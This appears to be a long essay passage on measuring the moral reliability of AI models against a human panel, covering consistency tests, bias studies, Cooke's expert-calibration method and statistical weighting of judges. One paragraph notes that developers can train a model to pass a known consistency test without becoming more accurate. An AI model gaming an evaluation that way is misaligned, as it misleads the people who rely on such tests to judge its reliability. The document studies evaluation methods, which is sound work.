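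Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, and then changed the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. Calling these decisions inconsistent requires assuming only that an extra crime never strengthens the case for bail. Similarly, if it is wrong to withhold a diagnosis from a patient who has asked for it once, it should still be wrong if she has asked three times.

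A panel can fail such a test even when every member passes. Ann, Ben and Carla were each consistent, but their majority verdicts contradicted one another, so at least one of the panel's three verdicts was wrong. The administrator therefore has to test the panel as a whole if she plans to use its majority verdicts.

When a principle conflicts with a verdict about a particular case, either could be wrong. A doctor who says that lying to patients is always wrong, but approves of a particular lie, may only need to drop the word "always" from the principle.

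### Do distractions change what models notice?

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, built an invariance test called MORPH-1K. It contains 1,000 short cases written by GPT-5.4, covering the five concerns of Moral Foundations Theory in four social settings. Eight models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each case. They did this first without distractions and then with three kinds:

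- a short positive, neutral or negative story placed before the case;
- irrelevant details added to the case itself;
- an unrelated earlier conversation with a chatbot.

The stories came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), which excluded any that were emotionally extreme or taught a moral lesson. Two experts checked a sample of 30 cases and agreed almost completely that the added details were irrelevant.

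Kilov and colleagues compared the lists with software that converts text into numbers and uses them to score how similar two passages are in meaning. Identical passages score 1. The researchers matched each feature with the closest one in the other list and averaged the scores. To set a threshold for failure, they also compared each model's lists for 500 pairs of unrelated cases. Each model's average for these pairs, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 across models, became its threshold.

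With distractions, the models' mean scores were between 0.80 and 0.86, and every model was at least 0.16 above its threshold. The number of features on the lists changed significantly for most combinations of model and distraction, but Kilov and colleagues think the models mostly divided the same content into more or fewer items. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored at or below the threshold in several conditions, so the test can detect at least some failures.

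This result is more encouraging than that of the 2025 experiment with messy cases, also led by Kilov. But the threshold is lenient. Suppose a model lists ten features of the hospital case and, after a distraction, repeats nine word for word but omits the tenth, that the patient asked a nurse whether she was dying. If the closest remaining match for the missing feature scores 0.6, the average is still 0.96. The model would pass easily despite omitting the fact that might decide the case. Kilov and colleagues concede that their measure may be too coarse to detect some moral changes.

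They also warn that invariance is "necessary but not sufficient" for moral sensitivity, and that their method is better at detecting failure than at certifying success. In their example, a model that gave generic, template-like answers would look perfectly stable. Their threshold should expose a completely generic model, because its lists for unrelated cases would match just as well, but a partly generic one could pass. Since the models gave no verdicts, the results also provide no reversal rate. A model could list both the patient's and the family's wishes every time and still be inconsistent about which matter more.

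### When yes and no change the verdict

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared moral decisions by language models and people, and found two biases in the models. In the first study, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans judged 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good. Two more studies, with 474 and 491 people, used reworded dilemmas and everyday ones adapted from Reddit.

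The first was omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. The models chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

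The second was a tendency to answer no. In the Reddit cases, the researchers asked both about doing something and about not doing it. The wording made a difference of 4.6 percentage points on average for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

A gap like this shows the minimum share of cases in which the judgment reversed. If a model favours helping a roommate in 80% of cases under one wording and 50% under the other, its judgment must have reversed in at least 30% of them. The largest gap therefore means a model's reliability is at most 83%, and the human gap means people's is at most 98%. But people may have contradicted themselves more often than their gap suggests, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

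Few people think the right answer depends on whether a question is worded to invite a yes or a no. But many philosophers think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and a judge who shares that view will sometimes prefer inaction on principle. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that deciding which biases a model should have is itself an ethical choice. A developer who trained an AI to treat acts and omissions alike would be taking a side in that dispute.

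Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. According to PsyPost, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version was strongly biased, but the version without chatbot training and a version trained on data from psychology experiments were not. Developers often base chatbot training on people's ratings of answers, and someone who rates one answer at a time can't see whether it contradicts another.

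In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on ten newer models to find out what causes the reversals. In a yes/no question, a model might favor a particular word, the option printed first or last, or agreement with whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these possible causes by changing the order of the options and replacing yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B.

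Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had the largest gap. Its probability of endorsing the same course of action differed by 91 percentage points between "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?". About 70 points came from a tendency to answer "no" and 21 from a tendency to choose the option printed last. In that format, the model could have been right at most 55% of the time. With reasoning on, the gap shrank by 70 points.

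GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had a much smaller gap of 8 points. But when it answered with neutral labels, it leaned 42 points towards whichever option affirmed the question. An ordinary yes/no test can miss this bias because a tendency to affirm and a tendency to avoid the word "yes" can cancel out.

The reversals were concentrated on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided. When models instead stated a decision in their own words, two other AI systems classified the statements and agreed 99.3% of the time. The decisions also correlated well with the models' separate numerical ratings of each option (median 0.87). The models seem to have fairly stable views that a forced yes or no can misrepresent, so the administrator should let the AI answer in a sentence and ask the panel to do the same.

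### Why the studies disagree

*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports the most pessimistic result, with contradiction rates of up to 78%. The researchers wrote four scenarios and worded each one three ways for each of three ethical theories: utilitarianism, deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties) and virtue ethics (which judges acts by the character they express). Three small open models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, answered all 36 prompts. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic, and the researchers checked for contradictions between answers to the same scenario under the same theory.

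The 78% figure comes from one scenario, about lying to a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. Under the deontological wordings, seven of its nine pairs conflicted. Across all scenarios and theories, 19 of 108 pairs (18%) conflicted.

In some of these conflicts, a sensible person could believe both answers. For example, one prompt describes a lie as violating a duty to tell the truth, and another describes telling the truth as neglecting a duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both end with the question "Is this morally correct?", so "this" means lying in the first prompt and telling the truth in the second. Llama hedged both times, but Nokhiz and colleagues count the answers as conflicting because one makes correctness depend on motives and consequences, and the other makes it depend on an obligation to weigh honesty against harm.

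The utilitarian wordings have a different problem. In a scenario about library funding, one prompt says that supporting small branches would do more good than adding convenience for city dwellers. Another says that an even split would reduce total library use. A good utilitarian should respond differently to these prompts because the consequences they describe are different. Nokhiz and colleagues suggest that the models may be adjusting to the benefits each prompt implies.

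| Study | Judges | What changed | What counted as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilov and colleagues | 8 models from 2026 | Irrelevant material | Lists no more alike than those for unrelated cases | Every model passed on average |
| Cheung and colleagues | 4 older chatbots, and people | Yes/no wording, and whether an option meant acting | A different decision | Wording gaps of 9.8 to 33.7 points |
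| Nokhiz and colleagues | 3 small open models | The considerations that the prompt stressed | Logical statements that conflicted | 18% of pairs |

The same model could produce all three results. It could identify the same considerations every time, emphasise whichever one the user has just mentioned, and switch between yes and no when it is close to undecided. Shifting emphasis in this way would be a real weakness in a hospital adviser, because families write persuasive letters. But the studies used different models and very different definitions of failure, so the 18% can't be compared directly with Kilov and colleagues' passing scores.

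### Should consistency raise a judge's weight?

Consistency can help the administrator decide how much weight to give the AI's verdict on a single case. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time overall and reverses itself on 30% of pairs. Its answers in the reversed pairs are right half the time, so its answers in the steady pairs must be right 86% of the time. The administrator could ask about each new case in two equivalent versions, give a steady verdict a weight of 1.79, and ignore a reversed one. But if the AI is right only 40% of the time overall, its steady answers are right just 36% of the time and should get a negative weight. Consistency therefore makes a verdict more credible only if the judge is right more than half the time overall, and the administrator needs other evidence to establish that.

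There is some evidence that steadier models agree more closely with public opinion. Across the 20 models in *EvalMORAAL*, those whose reasoning was more similar over five attempts tended to give moral ratings closer to the results of a large international opinion survey, with a correlation of 0.76. The steadiest model, GPT-4, ranked fourth in matching the survey. If the hospital's standard were public opinion, it could reasonably start by giving steadier models more weight.

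An inconsistent judge can still be a good one. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any person, yet Fluri and colleagues found positions where rotating or mirroring the board, which shouldn't matter, changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. Large errors were rare. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, only 0.6% of 200,000 positions produced a difference above 0.25. Letting Leela search eight times as many moves cut its failures to between a third and a sixth of what they had been, so consistency improved with skill, but slowly. An AI could also contradict itself on some moral questions and still be right more often than a person who never does.

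The easiest way to be consistent is to follow a rigid rule. GPT-3.5-turbo contradicted itself much less about bail than about future events. Fluri and colleagues think this is because a criminal record with only a few entries lets a model apply a simple rule, which needn't be correct. A panel member who always favours telling the patient will outscore, on consistency, a colleague who is still working out when to make exceptions. The administrator can add pairs in which a detail should change the verdict, such as the patient saying she doesn't want to know. A rigid judge will fail these, but both sides first have to agree that the detail matters.

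Variation can also be a sign of uncertainty. Two AIs might both put the probability that withholding is wrong at 60%. If such estimates are accurate, an AI that always gives the likelier answer will be right 60% of the time, while one that says "wrong" in 60% of its replies and "permissible" in the rest will be right 52% of the time. The first AI is slightly more reliable, but its answers don't show how close the question was, whereas the split in 100 answers from the second would. It would be better to ask both for a probability and test whether that stays the same.

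Finally, developers can train an AI to pass a particular consistency test. It can learn to give matching answers to known pairs of questions without getting more of them right, and it may not become more consistent on other tests. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. The share of pairs whose probabilities added up to more than 20 points above or below 100% fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But the share of questions for which paraphrasing changed the forecast by more than 20 points rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

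The administrator should therefore write new pairs, keep them from the developer, and have supporters of the AI and of the panel agree that the cases in each pair are equivalent before any judge answers. To estimate a reversal rate, she should draw the pairs at random from realistic cases. To find rare but dangerous failures, she needs a separate, deliberate search. In Fluri and colleagues' chess experiments, such a search found up to nine times more large errors than random sampling did.

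## Using questions with known answers as a guide to moral ones

A consistency test can lower an estimate of a judge's reliability, but it can't show that the judge is right more often than wrong. For that, the administrator might look at how the judge does on questions whose answers she can check, even if they aren't moral questions. Sinhababu (2022), in *The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions*, argues that such evidence can support moral conclusions. His method has three steps:

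1. Sort the mental processes that produce beliefs, so that a process's past success predicts its future success.
2. Measure each process's truth ratio, which is the share of its beliefs that are true. A tester can check its nonmoral beliefs against the facts, or count how often it leads people to contradict themselves or one another.
3. Raise or lower confidence in a moral belief according to the truth ratio of the process that produced it.

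Sinhababu imagines a man, Ed, who has paid to have his head frozen after death, expecting a future society to revive him. Ed admits that wishful thinking has misled him about sports, investing and love. But he says it has never been wrong about freezing his head, so he has no evidence that it is unreliable on that subject. Ed is mistaken, because a process that fails on several subjects will probably fail on another.

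Success on questions with known answers can also carry over to questions without them. Cummins used Galileo's telescope to argue that nobody can calibrate moral intuitions, but Sinhababu draws the opposite lesson from it. People could check a telescope against ships and lighthouses but not against Jupiter's moons, and astronomers who trusted it anyway made discoveries. In 1676, centuries before spacecraft could check what telescopes showed, Ole Rømer used eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io to estimate the speed of light at 214,000 kilometres per second, within 30% of the true value.

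The third step is simple only when someone has no other evidence. Suppose an urn holds 99 red marbles and one green one, and a person identifies colours correctly 90% of the time in dim light. If she draws a marble that looks green, the chance that it is green is only about 8%, because green marbles are rare. Sinhababu thinks that evidence for moral claims is usually scarce, so the truth ratio should count for more when judging them.

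### Two hundred thousand birds

Sinhababu gives intuitive reasoning about large numbers as one example of an unreliable process. When people mark one million on a line from one thousand to one billion, they often put it halfway along, although it belongs almost at the start. He suggests that the same process makes people treat very different amounts of harm as about equally bad. His evidence is a survey in which people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

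Sinhababu calls these figures median offers to save seabirds from an oil spill. The original study, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), reports them as mean offers to save migratory waterfowl from dying in waste-oil ponds. Exxon hired the researchers after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The median offer was $25 in all three groups. Each group had between 281 and 288 people, and their offers varied so much that the true average could have risen by about $37 between the smallest and largest number of birds, which would still be a tiny response to a hundredfold increase.

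It is less clear that poor number sense explains the result. Someone who puts one million exactly halfway between one thousand and one billion is using a logarithmic scale. On that scale, 200,000 is about 60% further from 1 than 2,000 is, but the average offer rose by only 10%. People may have decided how much they could afford to give to a good cause, rather than judging how bad the deaths would be. A better test would ask the same people to place numbers on a line and to rate how bad each loss of birds would be. If one process causes both mistakes, the people who misplace the numbers most should also be those whose ratings change least with the number of birds. Sinhababu accepts that his psychological examples need more evidence and offers them mainly to illustrate the method.

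### Do moral premises slip back in?

*The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) criticises Joshua Greene and Peter Singer's attempt to draw moral conclusions from psychology. Greene and Singer had argued that emotion drives verdicts such as "don't push the man off the footbridge", while verdicts that favour saving the most lives involve abstract reasoning. They concluded that people should distrust the emotional verdicts. Berker replies that such arguments either "rely on a shoddy inference" or depend on moral intuitions that make the neuroscience unnecessary. Calling an emotional reaction a sloppy shortcut to the moral truth requires some idea of what that truth is. Greene and Singer also say that the reaction responds to how close and personal the killing is, which they consider morally irrelevant, but whether it is irrelevant is itself a moral question.

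The bird study seems to have the same problem, because calling the flat offers a mistake assumes that 200,000 deaths are much worse than 2,000. Sinhababu's method avoids this assumption. If a process misplaces large numbers on a number line, we have reason to distrust its verdicts about large numbers of birds, even if we don't know the right verdict. Counting contradictions doesn't require a moral premise either.

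This answers Berker's charge about hidden moral premises, but the inference from nonmoral to moral beliefs could still be a bad one. Sinhababu defends the inference by arguing that a process's reliability depends on general conditions, not on subject matter. For example, people can't see most bacteria because they are too small, but one unusual species can grow to 0.75 millimetres, which is large enough to see. A rule about size predicts that people can see this species, while a rule that eyesight fails for bacteria does not.

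The telescope works for both ships and moons because light from both passes through the same lenses, but moral judgment may lack this advantage. Nobody has shown that moral truths influence people's beliefs in the way that facts about numbers do. Sinhababu replies that most theories that treat moral judgments as beliefs trace them to processes that also produce nonmoral beliefs, such as perception or rational intuition. He adds that a special moral faculty would be harder to believe in. He concedes that his method can fail. People are good at detecting other humans, but the same ability to detect agents may also lead them to believe in gods, whom he presumes not to exist. Someone who had checked this ability only on humans would have trusted it about gods too. He thinks people have to accept such failures because they would lose more by rejecting this kind of inference altogether.

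The results also depend on how finely the tester divides the processes. Suppose people disagree about sexual morality because different things disgust them. The unreliable process could be disgust about sex, disgust in general or emotion as a whole, and distrusting all emotion would cast doubt on far more moral beliefs than distrusting only disgust about sex. Sinhababu favours the broadest class that has one causal structure and a predictable success rate, and leaves the details to psychologists. Asking people how they reached a verdict may not reveal which process they used. Killoren, in *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement*, cites research suggesting that people often form a verdict well before they consciously reflect, even when they think they reasoned from principles.

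Sinhababu's illustration shows how much his method's results depend on these divisions. Suppose people learn that pleasure is good by observing their own experience, which is a reliable way to learn what an experience is like. Suppose also that all other basic moral beliefs come from a single emotional process, which has led people to opposite views even about genocide. His method then supports hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. Someone who divided the emotional process into several might find some of them reliable and so keep many more moral beliefs.

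### The same process in an AI

A language model uses one network for mathematics, forecasts and moral verdicts, but treating the whole network as one process is too broad. A high score in mathematics would then be evidence that the model is good at everything else it does, including writing poems. Following Sinhababu, a researcher could instead ask whether the same conditions, such as longer questions or unfamiliar wording, predict the model's mistakes in both mathematics and ethics. She could also disable parts of the network and see whether both abilities get worse.

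Developers can reward a model for correct answers in mathematics, but for moral questions they often have to rely on which answers people prefer. A model could therefore learn to check its work in mathematics but to please its reader on moral questions. MoReBench scores correlated only weakly with scores in mathematics and other subjects, but too few models were compared for this to be conclusive. A strong correlation would make morality less isolated in Nguyen's sense, but finding one requires moral scores that people already trust.

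Skill at forecasting can still help when a moral verdict depends on a prediction. Suppose the verdict about withholding the diagnosis depends on whether the truth would distress the patient and on whether that distress would justify deceiving her. The AI gets the prediction right 95% of the time and the moral judgment right with probability q. If its errors are independent and two mistakes cancel out, its reliability is:

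0.95 × q + 0.05 × (1 − q)

The AI is right 86% of the time when q is 0.9, but only half the time when q is 0.5, even though its forecasting is excellent.

### How Cooke's model scores experts

Risk analysts who need expert opinion on unanswered questions use test questions that are much closer to the real ones. The best-known method is the "classical model", which Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe how it works:

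1. Analysts combine the questions they care about with calibration questions from the same field, whose answers they know or will soon learn.
2. For each question, every expert gives a middle estimate and a range that she is 90% sure contains the true value.
3. Analysts score her statistical accuracy, which is the probability that an expert with correctly judged ranges would do at least this badly by luck. If 3 of 10 true values fall outside her ranges, the probability is 0.07. If 5 do, it is 0.002. (The full score also uses her middle estimates.)
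4. They give her a second score for how informative she is, which rises as her ranges get narrower.
5. They multiply the two scores. Experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get zero weight, and the others get weights in proportion to their combined scores.

In a study of the damage that invasive species do in the Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 calibration questions about 2006, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats had landed, before the government published the answers. Their accuracy scores ranged from less than two billionths to 0.45, and the expert who scored highest for informativeness was the least accurate. Only two experts received any weight in the weighted combination, which had an accuracy score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 when all nine counted equally.

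Credentials are a poor substitute for this kind of testing. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, only 87 of about 320 established experts had accuracy scores above 0.05. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of one another correlated with experience and publications but not with performance. When analysts set the weights using some of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, weighting experts by performance worked better than weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 studies. In newer data, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that performance weights improved predictions by 43% over a simpler way of averaging estimates, compared with 29% for equal weights.

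These tests still cover only calibration questions. Analysts eventually learned the answers to the questions they cared about in only two of the 45 earlier studies and in none of the 33 later ones. Even in engineering and ecology, there is little direct evidence that good scores on calibration questions predict accuracy on the real questions.

Cooke's model also gives a reason to doubt that mathematics scores indicate moral skill. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, make bad calibration questions because experts do no better on them than other people, and their scores don't predict how well they will do in their own field. Colson and Cooke add that the method suits quantities that are measurable in theory but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. It doesn't suit questions about the behaviour of a god, where no field has relevant measurements.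 Moral realists might compare the hospital's question to the one about toxicity, but they would have to explain what the related measurements are.

### Anchor questions for ethics

An anchor question is one whose answer everyone involved treats as known, so that they can use it to score judges. Ethics has three plausible sources of them:

| Anchor | Example | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
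| Factual premises | What share of patients in a forthcoming survey will say they wanted to know their diagnosis? | How much patients' wishes matter |
| Stated rules | Does the hospital's written policy allow this request? | Whether the policy is right |
| Undisputed moral cases | May a doctor hide a diagnosis in return for a bribe? | How the judge handles disputed cases |

Questions about factual premises most resemble Cooke's calibration questions. If the survey results are still unpublished, no AI can have been trained on them. But only undisputed cases test moral judgment itself. In *Moral Disagreement Concerning Abortion*, Gert (2010) gives the extreme example of whether it is acceptable to torture someone for the enjoyment of sadists. He complains that many philosophers overlook the possibility that most moral questions have a single correct answer while some don't. If he is right,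 a judge's score on undisputed cases can't show how reliable the judge is on some disputed ones, because those have no single correct answer.

Easy questions also do little to distinguish between good judges. Suppose the AI and every panel member answer 50 undisputed cases correctly. The administrator can be fairly confident that each of them is right at least 94% of the time on cases like these, but she can't rank them. If she also used 94% for the AI on contested cases, it would get a weight of 2.75. If the AI is right about only 60% of contested cases, its weight should be 0.41.

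Harder anchors would distinguish better between judges, but their answers are less certain. The administrator could group cases by how many people agree on the answer, and see how a judge's score changes as agreement falls from 99% to 80%. A falling score might mean that the judge struggles with hard cases, or that the majority is wrong more often and the judge is right to disagree.

A judge can also do well on one group of moral questions and badly on another. The three slaveholders would probably have given good answers about theft, bribery and broken promises among their neighbours, but nobody could have learned from those answers how they would judge the treatment of the people they enslaved. The administrator therefore needs anchors about deception and dying patients, but undisputed cases on those subjects are rare.

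AI systems have an extra advantage on undisputed cases, since their training text is full of sentences that condemn torture and bribery. New cases reduce this advantage only if they differ from the old ones in more than names and places. A tester could describe a lifesaving operation as a stranger cutting open an unconscious child, or hide a theft in a charming letter. An AI that judges by alarming words would get both wrong. People should take the same test, because they also learned many of these answers by hearing them repeated.

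The most serious objection to undisputed cases is that past consensus has been wrong, as the 1961 survey about telling cancer patients their diagnosis suggests. The administrator could try to use only verdicts shared by every period and culture, but Sinhababu points out that many societies have accepted genocide, so that would exclude even the verdict that genocide is wrong. His argument also gives reason to doubt any verdicts that every society has shared. If one process produces all religious beliefs, he says, disagreement between religions is a reason to doubt even the beliefs they share, such as belief in an afterlife. By the same reasoning, if one unreliable process produces most moral beliefs, agreement on a case doesn't make its answer safe to use as an anchor. Still, most people are surer that torturing someone for fun is wrong than of any theory about how they came to believe it,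 and they seem right to be.

### When the two sides share no anchors

Someone also has to choose the anchors, and *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) explains why one side can't simply use its own answers. In Elga's example, two friends consider themselves equally good at judging horse races. They judge a long series of close finishes and never learn the results. If one of them were entitled to 70% confidence in her own verdict whenever they disagreed, she could count the disagreements and conclude that she was the better judge. Elga calls this absurd, because she has only compared her answers with themselves. In his view, her confidence should match the probability she would have given, before judging the race, to being right if they disagreed.

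Elga thinks this doesn't require people to suspend judgment on almost every controversial question, even though they usually know thoughtful people who disagree with them. Suppose a woman and her friend Beth disagree about abortion. They have also disagreed about whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are. So even before thinking about abortion, the woman expects Beth to get it wrong and doesn't regard her as an equal on the subject.

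Beth could object that this relies on other disputed views, and ask the woman to set them all aside. Elga replies that this would remove so much of her moral outlook that there would be no fact about how reliable she takes Beth to be. Beth's skill at mathematics or film criticism wouldn't help, because the two may also disagree about which skills go with good moral judgment. In a dispute this wide, they have no neutral way to choose anchors. If they shared most of their outlook and differed only about abortion and a few related questions, Elga thinks the woman would have to give Beth's view significant weight.

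The administrator can find out how much the two sides disagree before she tests the AI or the panel. Supporters of each could propose 50 anchors, and both sides would answer all 100 in secret. She would keep only the questions on which their answers match. Suppose she keeps 80, including only 2 of the 20 about telling patients the truth. The two sides then agree about a great deal but have almost no common standard for the question the hospital has to decide. She can still score both judges on how well they predict patients' reactions to bad news, and report the result as accuracy about patients, not about ethics.

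## Turning estimates into weights and a testable claim

The administrator doesn't know any judge's exact reliability, which the weight formula requires. But she can work out which reliabilities fit her evidence and check whether they all lead to the same decision. In the earlier example, the two AIs agreed with each other 90% of the time, and the nurse agreed with each AI 66% of the time. The three-judge formula wrongly ranked the AIs above the nurse because it assumed that all three judges' errors were independent. This time, the administrator assumes that the AIs may share errors to an unknown degree.

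### What the agreement rates allow

Let a be the reliability of each AI and n the nurse's. Assume that the two AIs are equally reliable, that all three judges beat chance, that each is equally likely to err whichever answer is correct, and that the nurse's errors are independent of the AIs'. The agreement formula then still holds for the nurse and either AI:

(2a − 1) × (2n − 1) = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32

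The nurse can't be right more than 100% of the time, so 2a − 1 is at least 0.32 and each AI is right at least 66% of the time. The formula no longer holds between the two AIs, but their answers still set an upper limit on their reliability. One of them is wrong on each of the 10% of questions where they disagree, so each AI errs on at least 5% of all questions and is right at most 95% of the time. If the AIs are right 95% of the time, the nurse is right about 68% of the time.

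The agreement rates are therefore consistent with a reliability of 66% to about 95% for each AI and about 68% to 100% for the nurse. The more reliable the AIs are, the less reliable the nurse must be. All three are equally reliable, at about 78%, when 2a − 1 is the square root of 0.32.

Each AI errs alone on 5% of the questions, so the correlation between their errors is 1 − 0.05/(a(1 − a)). When they give the same verdict, that verdict's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of how often both are right to how often both are wrong, or ln((a − 0.05)/(0.95 − a)).

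| Each AI | Nurse | Correlation of the AIs' errors | Weight of the AIs' shared verdict | Nurse's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 100% | 0.78 | 0.74 | Infinite |
| 70% | 90% | 0.76 | 0.96 | 2.20 |
| 78% | 78% | 0.71 | 1.48 | 1.28 |
| 85% | 73% | 0.61 | 2.08 | 0.99 |
| 95% | 68% | 0 | 5.77 | 0.75 |

Every row fits the same agreement rates. If the first row is correct, the administrator should always follow the nurse, but if the last is correct, she should follow the AIs whenever they both disagree with the nurse.

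The nurse is the better judge only if the correlation between the AIs' errors is above about 0.71. The average correlation in Kohli's panel, 0.39, would put each AI at 91% and the nurse at 70%, and even the highest correlation between any pair, 0.60, would leave the AIs ahead. But these correlations come from a language task, and two versions of one company's model could easily share more errors on moral questions.

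The range also depends on the assumption that the nurse is independent. Without it, and without assuming that anyone beats chance, the same agreement rates are consistent with a reliability of 5% to 95% for each AI and 0 to 100% for the nurse. Chang and Zhang (2026) prove a general version of this in *Multi-Agent Screening*. If judges respond to a shared picture of each case, and the correct answer affects their verdicts only through that picture, then no statistic of their verdicts can distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one, however many judges there are.

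Sampling error widens the range further. With 100 questions, a measured agreement of 66% could reflect a true rate between 57% and 75%, so the ranking could flip anywhere from about 68% to 86%.

### From a range to a decision

If the administrator thinks an AI is equally likely to be 66% or 95% reliable, one verdict from it has an 80.5% chance of being right, which gives it a weight of 1.42. She should average the reliabilities before converting them to a weight. Averaging the two weights instead would give 1.80, because the weight rises steeply as reliability approaches 100%.

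With several judges, she should average the probability that each side is right. Suppose she considers the 70% and 85% rows of the table equally likely. When both AIs disagree with the nurse, they are right 22% of the time in one row and 75% in the other. The average is 49%, so the evidence gives her almost no reason to prefer either side.

In a yes/no vote among three judges, the weights affect the result only by determining whether one judge has more than half of the total. If the nurse does, she decides every question. If nobody does, the result is an ordinary majority vote. These two rules give different answers only on the 29% of questions where both AIs disagree with the nurse, so choosing the wrong rule could reduce the administrator's accuracy by up to 29 percentage points.

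She would therefore learn most from those disputed questions. Suppose both sides could settle 20 of them, chosen at random. She would expect the AIs to be right on about 4 if their reliability is 70% and about 15 if it is 85%. Choosing only the disputes that are easy to settle would bias the result, and there may be few moral disputes that both sides can settle.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show why she needs outside information of this kind in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. They study how to estimate the share of items in a category, such as toxic comments, when AI models' errors may depend on one another in any way. The models' reports alone are consistent with any share from 0 to 100%. Assuming that models are at least as likely to flag a toxic comment as a harmless one doesn't narrow the range, because models that can't tell the two apart also satisfy that assumption.

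A checked minimum for a model's accuracy narrows the range of possible estimates. Suppose the AI calls 30% of families' requests wrong, and an outside test has shown that it correctly classifies at least 80% of wrong requests and at least 90% of permissible ones. Then between 22% and 38% of the requests are wrong. Chen and colleagues also recommend recording which model gave which answer, because a simple vote count doesn't show which models agreed. In their example with three models, using each model's own accuracy roughly halved the range.

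### Five ways to set the weights

Suppose the administrator learned that each AI is right 70% of the time and the nurse 90%. The table shows how five methods would divide the total weight.

| Method | Each AI | Nurse | Who wins if both AIs disagree with the nurse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | The AIs |
| Weights from reliability alone | 22% | 56% | The nurse |
| Halfway between those two | 28% | 45% | The AIs |
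| One vote split between the AIs | 25% | 50% | Neither |
| Weights from the covariance of errors | 16% | 67% | The nurse |

In this case, equal weights do badly. But the administrator has to estimate the reliabilities, and research on forecasting gives good reasons to distrust weights based on rough estimates. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of this research, reports that a plain average of forecasts often beats more sophisticated weighting. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because giving better forecasters more weight ought to help. The usual explanation is that errors in estimating the weights cancel the gain. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) explains that estimated weights can be further from the best ones than equal weights are.

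Equal weights are right for independent judges who are equally reliable. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition for averaging forecasts. Equal weights minimise the variance of the combined error if the variance of a forecaster's errors plus their covariances with everyone else's errors comes to the same total for every forecaster. In the hospital example the total is 0.37 for each AI and 0.09 for the nurse, so the condition is far from met.

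When the condition nearly holds, getting the weights wrong does little harm. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) reports that the best weight is hardest to estimate, and matters least, where forecasters are most alike. It also reports that there is no limit to how badly equal weighting can do in the worst case. For example, if a hospital gave equal votes to one excellent judge and eight copies of a bad one, the copies would outvote the excellent judge whenever they disagreed.

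Estimated weights work best when judges differ a lot and have answered enough questions. *AGORA* shows how many questions are enough. It estimates each item's quality and each judge's skill together from graded ratings, without an answer key. It measures skill as the correlation between a judge's ratings and the true quality, not as the share of verdicts that are right. In one example, five judges have correlations of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The best weights are proportional to r/(1 − r²), where r is a judge's correlation, so the strongest judge gets almost five times the weight of the weakest.

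In theory, estimated weights should beat a plain average half the time with 23 items and 90% of the time with 53. In 4,000 simulated datasets, they did so 47% of the time with 25 items and 96% with 100. The number of items needed is inversely proportional to the square of the variation between judges, so halving that variation would raise the two theoretical figures to about 92 and 212. If the judges are similar, estimated weights could need hundreds of items to beat a plain average, and the gain would be very small.

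Tests with real AI judges gave similar results. With 25 items, estimated weights beat the plain average in 8 of 10 groups of judges on news summaries and 9 of 10 on dialogue, but only 4 of 10 on translations. The weights were especially useful when some judges were bad. Adding eight judges who rated at random to panels rating summaries lowered the plain average's correlation with human ratings from 0.52 to 0.41, while AGORA's stayed at 0.55.

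To benefit fully, the hospital would have to ask judges for graded ratings, such as how wrong an act is from 1 to 5. On yes/no questions, the method has no advantage over the Dawid–Skene model. On a five-point scale, Dawid–Skene needed roughly ten times as many items to reach the same accuracy in one simulation, because it doesn't use the order of the ratings. Even with graded ratings, the method assumes that the judges' errors are independent, and any bias they all share carries over into its weights.

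A compromise is to pull the estimated weights towards equality:

weight = λ × equal weight + (1 − λ) × estimated weight

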